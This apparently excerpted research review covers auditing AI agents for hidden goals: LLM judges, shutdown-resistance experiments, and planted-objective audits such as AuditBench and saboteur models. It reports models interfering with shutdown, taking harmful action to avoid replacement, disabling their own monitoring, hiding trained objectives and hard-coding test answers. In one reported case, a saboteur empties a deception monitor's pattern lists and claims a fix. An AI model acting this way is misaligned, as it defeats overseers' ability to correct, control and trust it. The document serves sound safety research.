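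Rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6–9% of verdicts, so changing the screenshots had no larger effect than noise. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen also made no consistent difference. In one failed run, the instruction required the command `git status`, which never appeared in the terminal, but the judge gave more weight to the agent's account of its work than to that evidence.

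Sun and colleagues conclude that judges are lenient because they trust the agent's narrative. The examples support this more clearly than the measurements do. Removing the reasoning alone lowered the judges' performance by only 1.8 points, so the record of actions made up much of the useful text. An action log can also mislead a judge if a click it lists had no effect. The prompt already warned the judges that the history might contain false claims of success and that listed actions might not have worked. Sun and colleagues suggest telling judges to verify completion explicitly, but they haven't tested this.

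Screenshots mattered more in a study of phone agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 runs that people had labelled. Their simplest judge read the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spread across the run, without the agent's reasoning. With Gemini 3 Flash, it reached 90.9% accuracy. Using up to 48 screenshots instead of only the final one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. The two results are compatible because the judges had different inputs. Sun and colleagues varied mainly the last few screens, and their judges could usually learn from the text what had happened earlier. Wang and colleagues' judge had less text to rely on and saw more of the run.

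The reliance on text is a particular problem for auditing because coding agents' reports often contain unfaithful claims. If developers train agents with rewards from a judge that treats these reports as accurate, the agents could also learn to claim success confidently.

The study of phone agents suggests, as a precaution, giving the judge the logged actions and screenshots from the whole run but withholding the agent's reasoning and closing message. An auditor could also collect verdicts with and without the reasoning and examine the runs where they differ. In OSReward, the verdicts differed on about one run in nine, although some of those differences would be noise.

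Showing the judge only the answer and withholding the log would be a poor precaution. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that saw only a customer's request and the agent's final answer. The judge wrongly flagged 33% of correct runs, even though it was instructed not to treat being unable to verify something as evidence of a fault.

People can also accept false successes. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a shopping task in which a simulated customer asked an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck. The agent got 12 of its 13 tool calls right and said that the changes were complete, but one order had not changed. The customer was satisfied, and a human panel gave the conversation an average of 5.5 out of 7. Only a check of the shop's records revealed the error.

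### Actions the instruction did not ask for

An agent with a second goal might complete its instruction and also do something extra. A verdict of success would not reveal this, so an auditor needs a critic that detects actions outside the instruction.

Sun and colleagues had annotators rate the successful runs for "alignment". A run scored 1 if every action served the task, and 0.5 if it included a minor unrequested action whose effects were negligible or reversed by the end. Of the 439 rated runs, 380 scored 1 and 59 scored 0.5. The researchers removed the only run with a lasting violation of the user's intent.

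The judges were scored by macro-recall, the share of correct ratings at each level, averaged across levels. A judge that always picks the same level gets 50%. GPT-5.5 did best, with 58.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 52.9%. Some judges fell below 50% because they had wrongly marked successful runs as failures, and a failed run gets no alignment rating. Most judges gave the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done. The judges were better at noticing wasted steps, where the best score was 71.4%.

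These scores come from small lapses, such as an accidental click on an advertisement, and a serious violation might be easier to spot. But judges also did poorly on side effects in other tests. In the AgentRewardBench study, when GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. In the November 2026 test, the language-model judges' F1 was 27–34% for side effects, which occurred in only 19 runs, and 84–90% for repetitive behaviour. In one 195-step AgentHorizon recording, someone published a list of software changes that the instruction hadn't asked them to publish, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the run a success.

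Repetition is visible in the action log, but whether an action counts as a side effect depends on what the user wanted and would have allowed. An auditor who relies on a critic will therefore get its least reliable judgements on some of the steps that reveal the most about a hidden goal.

### A cheaper judge

Judging all of OSReward's runs once cost $86 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. That is affordable for an audit but not for reinforcement learning, where even a modest training run may need 51,200 verdicts. At the same price per verdict, that many would cost over $4,000 with Opus 4.8 and about $2,300 with GPT-5.5.

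Sun and colleagues therefore trained two open models, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, with about 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. They had several strong judges assess a large collection of trajectories and kept those on which nearly all the judges agreed. The models first learned to imitate the judges' reasoning and verdicts from 96,600 examples. They then trained by reinforcement learning on about 3,100 more, mostly false successes that the partly trained model sometimes judged correctly. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong one, and 0 for an answer in the wrong format.

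| Model | All runs: accuracy | Hard runs: successes accepted | Hard runs: failures caught | Hard runs: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 76.7% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 68.6% | 60.1% | 64.3% |

Producing the 51,200 verdicts with OS-Shepherd-9B would cost about $68. On the full set, it judges better than the model it was trained from. On the hard set, it mainly became stricter. It caught four times as many failures but rejected a third of the successes, so its balanced accuracy rose by only six points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning stage mainly changed which errors the model made rather than how many.

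The training labels also limit what the models can learn. Requiring the judges to agree removes many random mistakes, but the judges all tend to accept failed runs, so they may have agreed that some failed runs succeeded. Discarding the runs they disagreed on also removed many of the cases a better judge would need to learn from.

### When the benchmark's own check is wrong

Researchers often evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with a benchmark's own checks. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with existing desktop benchmarks on about a quarter of verdicts, though some of those disagreements may be due to errors in the benchmarks' checks.

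*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Without seeing those labels, two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. In the final labels, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

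| Benchmark | Failures examined | Valid run rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one of the broken tasks, the agent had to report a battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. Some of the live-web tasks failed because a search engine was down or a page required visitors to prove they were human.

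This error rate can be consistent with the AgentRewardBench finding that rule-based checks rejected 44% of successful runs, because the two percentages measure different things. Suppose that 30 of every 100 runs succeed. With that study's precision and recall, the checks would accept about 20 runs and reject 80, of which 13 had succeeded. They would therefore reject 44% of the successful runs, but only about 16% of their failure verdicts would be wrong.

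Dong and colleagues did not examine runs that the benchmarks had passed, so their audit doesn't show how often the checks accept failed runs. Screenshots helped the auditing models find wrongly rejected runs. One model found 14 with screenshots and 8 without, and the other found 10 with screenshots and 6 without.

They also classified the 122 genuine failures by the earliest decisive mistake. The most common, in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show no results. Only 18 runs failed mainly because the agent violated the instruction, and these are the runs an auditor looking for a different goal would have most reason to examine. The classification is uncertain because the two language models agreed only moderately on the causes of failure (kappa = 0.41).

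## Testing rival explanations of an agent's behaviour

When several goals fit the log of a finished run, an auditor who can run the agent again can test them against each other. With only a short list of rival goals, the procedure can be simpler than Amin and Singh's series of designed environments:

1. List the goals that could explain the recorded behaviour, and include ordinary mistakes.
2. Find a change to the instructions or the environment for which these explanations predict different actions.
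3. Run the agent many times with and without the change.
4. Compare how often the behaviour occurs.

### Rerunning the test-editing example

The most probable goal of the coding agent that read the specification and then changed a test's expected value was to correct a wrong test, with a probability of 0.75. Getting a passing report had a probability of 0.08. Suppose the test did contradict the specification. The next table gives invented probabilities that the agent edits the test in three versions of the task.

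| Version of the task | Repairing the program | Getting a passing report | Correcting a wrong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 50% | 60% |
| Test agrees with the specification | 2% | 50% | 5% |
| Report comes from a separate copy of the tests, which the agent can't edit | 2% | 5% | 60% |

If the test agrees with the specification, an agent that corrects wrong tests has no reason to edit it, but an agent that wants a passing report still does. One run in which the agent edits the correct test raises the probability of "getting a passing report" from 0.08 to 0.49, and a second raises it to 0.91. The calculation assumes the agent has the same goal in every run.

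If the report comes from a separate copy of the tests, the agent can no longer produce a passing report by editing the tests. But telling the agent about the copy may suggest that someone is checking its work. The auditor should therefore add a control version that mentions the copy but still takes the report from the tests the agent can edit.

Zhong and colleagues used another change that would suit this purpose. In some tasks they duplicated a test and gave the copy a different expected value, so that no program could pass both. An agent that wants to correct the tests should remove the one that contradicts the specification, whereas an agent that only wants to pass could remove either.

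The list of goals may still be too short. An agent that wants to finish quickly would behave much like one that wants a passing report. To tell them apart, the auditor could require edits to twenty files for a pass. An agent that wants to finish quickly would be more likely to give up and report a failure.

### Comparing rates

A single rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret. Suppose a newly trained model interferes with shutdowns less often than its predecessor. It may care less about its own survival, or it may be less willing to interfere with anything that people have set up. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing situations in which interference would change the outcome with situations in which it wouldn't. Only a model that cares about the outcome should behave differently between the two.

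They measure such changes in odds, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the rate of the behaviour. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by only 1.2, although both are four percentage points. If the auditor varies several features of the situation independently, a logistic regression can estimate the effect of each one:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

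Here each F is a feature, each c gives its effect and b is a baseline for the particular model and scenario.

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, applied this to 23 models in 11 scenarios, with over 600,000 runs. In one scenario, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. Six of the 12 features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent working out how to advance a goal. These included whether the agent faced replacement and whether its action would succeed. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

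Strategic and non-strategic features predicted the behaviour about equally well. The four largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Threatening the model was not among them, so an auditor who sees an agent misbehave under threat shouldn't assume that the threat was the reason.

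Searching for a behaviour can also bias the comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they had to modify the scenarios to produce some. Suppose an auditor tries 50 wordings that all include a threat, runs each one 20 times, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% for every wording. At least one wording will more likely than not show a rate of 20% or higher. If the auditor keeps that wording, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect. To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their modifications on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

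### The dispute over shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown. Their goal may have been to finish the problems, to keep running, or to solve what they treated as a puzzle.

In Palisade's first tests, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction about it. Clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but didn't always stop it. Codex-mini, another OpenAI model, interfered in 47% of runs even when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown before the task was finished.

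*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended these tests to thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. Models differed widely in how often they resisted shutdown, and the highest rate was 97% despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

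Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that conflicting instructions explained the model's behaviour, since it was told to finish the maths problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| Instruction or situation | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
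| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the maths problems | 100% |

The researchers counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, even looking around first, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini interfered in the other 93% of runs. Palisade instead counted successful interference. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions.

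A model that wanted to keep running would have reason to resist even after finishing its task, and more reason if it expected to be wiped. Gemini's written reasoning also supports the simpler explanation. When it had an advance instruction but didn't comply immediately, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or save its progress. In 89% of those cases, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the challenge. Written reasoning can be inaccurate, so the changes in behaviour are better evidence.

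Palisade found some evidence for a survival motive. When it warned models that they would never run again, all of them interfered more often. That is compatible with seeing no interference in 1,000 runs under a clear instruction. If the instruction has already cut the chance of interference to one in 10,000, a threat could double it and 1,000 runs would still probably show no interference. Finding none in 1,000 runs means only that the true rate is probably below about 0.3%.

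Critics of the reanalysis also objected that interfering with shutdown to finish a task is what they were worried about. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. On this view, Gemini's compliance shows that an explicit instruction outweighed that reason, and an instruction about shutdown wouldn't stop an agent from finishing a task in other harmful ways. A defender of the reanalysis replied that a goal that comes from the prompt is much easier to control than one the model has in every situation.

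Another objection was based on tests by Anthropic, in which most models took harmful action to avoid being replaced even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared the company's aims. Anthropic suspected that a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning and suspicion of the setup together led to this. Those tests used a different scenario, so they don't show that a survival motive affected the maths task.

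Palisade's results show that some models don't reliably accept a shutdown even when explicitly told to. The DeepMind results make the assigned task the best explanation for the behaviour of the three models tested in that environment, but they don't rule out a weak preference for survival. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

The behaviour of agents in ordinary use can be similarly hard to explain. In March 2026, OpenAI said that its internal coding agents could be too eager to work around restrictions, but that it had seen no evidence of motives beyond the assigned task. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for two later incidents, which it thought might be "benign" over-persistence. OpenAI could test this by rerunning similar tasks with restrictions that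 don't get in the way of the task. If over-persistence is the cause, the agents should work around those restrictions less often.

### Measuring whether there is a goal to find

These comparisons assume that some goal explains the behaviour, but an agent may be acting from habit or almost at random. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random:

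score = max over α of E[Σ (log π_α(a | s) − log(1 ÷ n))]

where π_α is a Boltzmann policy for the goal, α sets how consistently that policy chooses better actions, and n is the number of possible actions. The average is over the agent's actual behaviour.

One example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy also gives that move a probability of 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's choice is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69. Ten decisions would favour the goal of reaching the cheese over random choice by about seven to one for the first mouse and about 1,000 to one for the second.

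An easy goal gets a low score even if the agent pursues it perfectly, because random behaviour would often achieve it. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, so the auditor has to check whether the agent is seeking the goal or avoiding it. Any agent that always acts the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions, so the auditor has to define the goal by its results, such as a working program. A log alone isn't enough to calculate the score, because the auditor has to try other policies in the environment.

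This measure also gives a low score to an agent that tries hard but lacks the necessary skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, adjust for ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model is asked to measure blocks with an inaccurate tool and build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The researchers first test how accurately the model measures a block when that is its only task, then simulate the tower it would build with that accuracy. If random choice gives 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm and the actual tower is 16.2 cm, the model gained 1.2 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so its score is 0.6.

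Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

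Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model that learned in training to keep its work short might score poorly because it is pursuing brevity. A low score could therefore lead an auditor to look for a competing goal, but it wouldn't identify that goal. The method also assumes that the model does its best on the separate subtasks. If the model deliberately measured badly in the first test, the researchers would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

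Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that approaches cheese may have a specific goal or a general one, and the observer decides which to test. If a second mouse is present, moving away from the cheese could be a bluff. These objections undermine claims about how goal-directed an agent is in general. They matter less to an auditor who wants to know which of two named goals better predicts what an agent will do, though the auditor still has to choose and define the goals.

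### Evidence from inside the model

An agent may also choose a poor action because it is wrong about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to separate such mistakes from a lack of goal-directedness. In its main behavioural test, GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids towards a target, and the researchers checked whether each move followed a shortest route. On average, 97.3% of moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a particular layout.

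The useless keys that distracted the agent in some runs also affected its choice of route. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the target in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, which would explain the detours without a separate goal of collecting keys.

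To estimate what the model believed about each grid, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). The probes identified the contents of about 70% of squares, locating the agent and the target roughly but often missing walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map decoded by the probes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on that map, so many apparent failures may have been sensible moves based on false beliefs. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because a misplaced target will sometimes make a wrong move look right.

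A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Altering the activations to represent a different position for the agent or target changed the model's choices only when the researchers altered every layer at once. The study therefore doesn't establish that the decoded beliefs caused the moves.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found clearer evidence of cause and effect in the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. Their prompts listed two to four subtasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. The researchers identified 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to later text, whose outputs represented the next subtask. They could turn these outputs into a correct description of the subtask more than 90% of the time at the start of a new line, before the model had written any code for it. When they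 inserted the outputs into a different program in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same operation.

The model seemed to reread its goal from the prompt while it worked. The researchers took a broader set of 250 attention heads and replaced the information they read from the task description with information from another prompt. The model then switched to the other prompt's next subtask about 94% of the time. A goal learned in training may not be written in the prompt, so the same method might not find it.

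Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried the method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. A user wrote that they'd had enough of their husband and asked what to do. The readout from just before the answer pointed to ending the relationship, but the model recommended confronting him in one big argument. The readout matched the answer's drastic tone but not its advice. The researchers present such cases only as examples.

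This kind of readout might show that the test-editing agent is about to change the expected value. It wouldn't necessarily show whether the agent wants a correct test or a passing report, because both goals lead to that step.

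## Audits of models with a planted objective

An auditor who concludes that a model has a hidden goal usually has no known answer to check that conclusion against. Researchers can create a known answer by training an objective into a model, then asking auditors who don't know the objective to identify it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a blind auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when people would not want it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors. The model also exploited errors left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than just a list of habits.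 Pursuing this objective included hiding it, because one supposed error was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the teams with an investigator agent, a language model that questions the target and uses other tools on its own. The agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many copies raised the success rate to 42%.

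A technique that works on one model may fail on a close copy. When Marks and colleagues had their model continue a third-person description of its odd behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about reward-model errors. That is enough for an auditor who can easily draw hundreds of samples. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist questioning. The rate for the rebuilt model was close to zero.

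### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that hard-codes the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Only some of these are objectives. One model has the hidden objective of getting users attached to it, but "hard-codes test answers" describes what a model does, not why, like "edits the test" in the earlier coding example.

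Each behaviour appears in four models, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess:

- **Planting:** The researchers used either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe it.
- **Concealment:** They trained the model either on rewritten answers that reveal nothing, or with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. KTO made confessions rarer.

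The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes 25,000 tokens while investigating and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour, with no penalty for wrong guesses. This is a lower standard than naming the behaviour with confidence. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
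| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of those three, with the investigator writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
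| Altering the model's activations to promote honesty | 22.3% |

Success depended at least as much on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. The best tool, plain-text continuation, succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall average implies a rate of about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations.

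This is probably because the documents are plain text about the model's behaviour, so a model that continues plain text may reproduce their content. A goal that arose in ordinary training would not normally come with thousands of documents describing it, so the 31% may better indicate how well this tool would do in a real audit.

Tools that read or alter the model's activations helped investigators on some targets. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the KTO-trained models, investigators' success was three to four percentage points lower with them than with chat alone.

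Investigators also failed to use good evidence when they had it. For a model that hard-codes test answers, one tool picked out internal features related to competitive programming, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another model becomes peppier as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators misread it as sycophancy. In both cases the difficult step was thinking of the right candidate explanation. Plan recognition also fails at this step if the true goal is missing from its list of candidates.

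A tool can help by suggesting a possible behaviour for investigators to test for. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaves normally with everyone else. Investigators who could only chat with the model rarely noticed this. When the model had to write the user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Investigators then identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker concealment training.

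### Do the models show their planted behaviour?

A planted behaviour is a fair target for an audit only if the model exhibits it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 13 AuditBench models before using them in experiments, with two criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of responses to prompts designed to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed the untrained model's, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

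Seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed were meant to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russia, write reward functions that are easy to exploit, and hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

This doesn't invalidate AuditBench's published scores, which come from the Llama models, because Kane and colleagues tested smaller versions built on Qwen3-14B. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every Llama model showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did, although that is an easier standard to meet. Flattery and self-promotion failed the check on Qwen, but investigators reliably found both in the Llama models by chatting with them. A behaviour meant to be subtle, such as a slight political preference, could also be present and still miss a 50% threshold.

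The check makes low scores harder to interpret. Suppose that six in 13 of the hardest Llama models also barely showed their behaviour, and that investigators never identified those. An overall success rate of 22.2% would then be about 41% on the remaining models. Comparisons between tools are safer, because every tool was tested on the same models.

Sheshadri and colleagues had already found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs rewarded the model for writing a user's message instead of its own answer. The affected models sometimes wrote user messages during audits. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

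### Questioning a copy

An auditor who can't get a model to confess its hidden behaviour might be able to get a confession from a copy trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained fresh versions of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate document-trained AuditBench models on ordinary chat requests. The copies picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. Under a prompt that pressed for disclosure, the originals with weaker concealment training confessed 22% of the time, while their copies confessed 65% of the time at the point in training when they confessed most often.

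These confessions helped an auditor that didn't know the behaviour in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw three random responses, with no list of candidate behaviours, and identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% of the time for the originals.

The method worked much less well on the KTO-trained models, whose copies confessed 7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the originals. It can also produce false confessions. When pressed to name a goal, a copy of a model with no planted objective often made one up. It "confessed" to seeking emotional attachment, and to promoting itself, in up to 16.5% of responses.

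### Planted and naturally arising objectives

Planted objectives may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, while a tendency that emerged over months of varied training could be more spread out.

Planting can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks, using the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The technique revealed the quirks better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Some AuditBench models also show signs of damage. When Prasanna and colleagues asked one trained with KTO to classify a sentence, it replied with praise addressed to Anthropic's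 safety staff. Because planting can make an objective easier or harder to find, a score on planted objectives can't simply be adjusted up or down to predict performance on natural ones.

One partial remedy is to test the same method on both planted behaviours and ones that nobody is known to have planted. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already has the behaviour to learn it faster. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models that passed their check from the untrained model. They also tested it on a behaviour not known to be planted: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of training them all, compared with none for two behaviours that the model wasn't known to have. However, the auditor must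 already suspect the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method gives false alarms.

Naturally arising misalignment may not involve a secret objective. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, follows up an Anthropic finding that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during training later misbehaved in unrelated situations. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, but they had pursued that task recklessly and explained away signs that the systems were real. An auditor who is excellent at uncovering secret loyalties could still miss this kind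 of recklessness.

Audits of models with a planted objective also don't test what happens when a model recognises that it is being audited and behaves well until the audit ends. According to Prasanna and colleagues, no existing model with a planted objective does this reliably.

### Agents that act through tools

Most of these audits rely on conversation, but an agent's goal may show only in what it does over many steps. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly on records of coding sessions, to sabotage work at Anthropic, and added two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent put all five through simulated tasks, and a human auditor had two hours to work out which were saboteurs.

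The auditor classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one session, an agent had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor used to detect deception and reported the problem fixed. Emptying the lists might well have stopped the crashes, so a careless engineer could have done the same. But the auditor had several examples for each saboteur, and in some sessions the model stated its intention outright in its written reasoning.

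Without the human, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual sessions almost always noted the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of sessions into an average score and an overall report. The human found most of the evidence by reading the sessions with the highest scores. An auditor who looks only at averages can therefore miss a goal that is obvious in a few sessions.

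The task was easier than naming an unknown goal because the auditor knew to look for sabotage and had only two labels to choose from. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

A limited search found no benchmark that plants an objective in a tool-using agent and asks observers to name it from the record alone. SHADE-Arena (Kutasov and colleagues, 2025) has some of the necessary parts. In each of its 17 tasks, such as booking travel or completing bank transactions, an agent has at least 20 tools and typically works for 35 to 150 turns. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used two of these tasks to test whether agents could learn to report their own hidden objectives. The agent's instructions contained the objective and an order not to disclose it. Researchers could use the same runs to test observers by removing the secret instructions from the record, mixing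 in runs that never had any, and asking the observers what each agent was trying to achieve.
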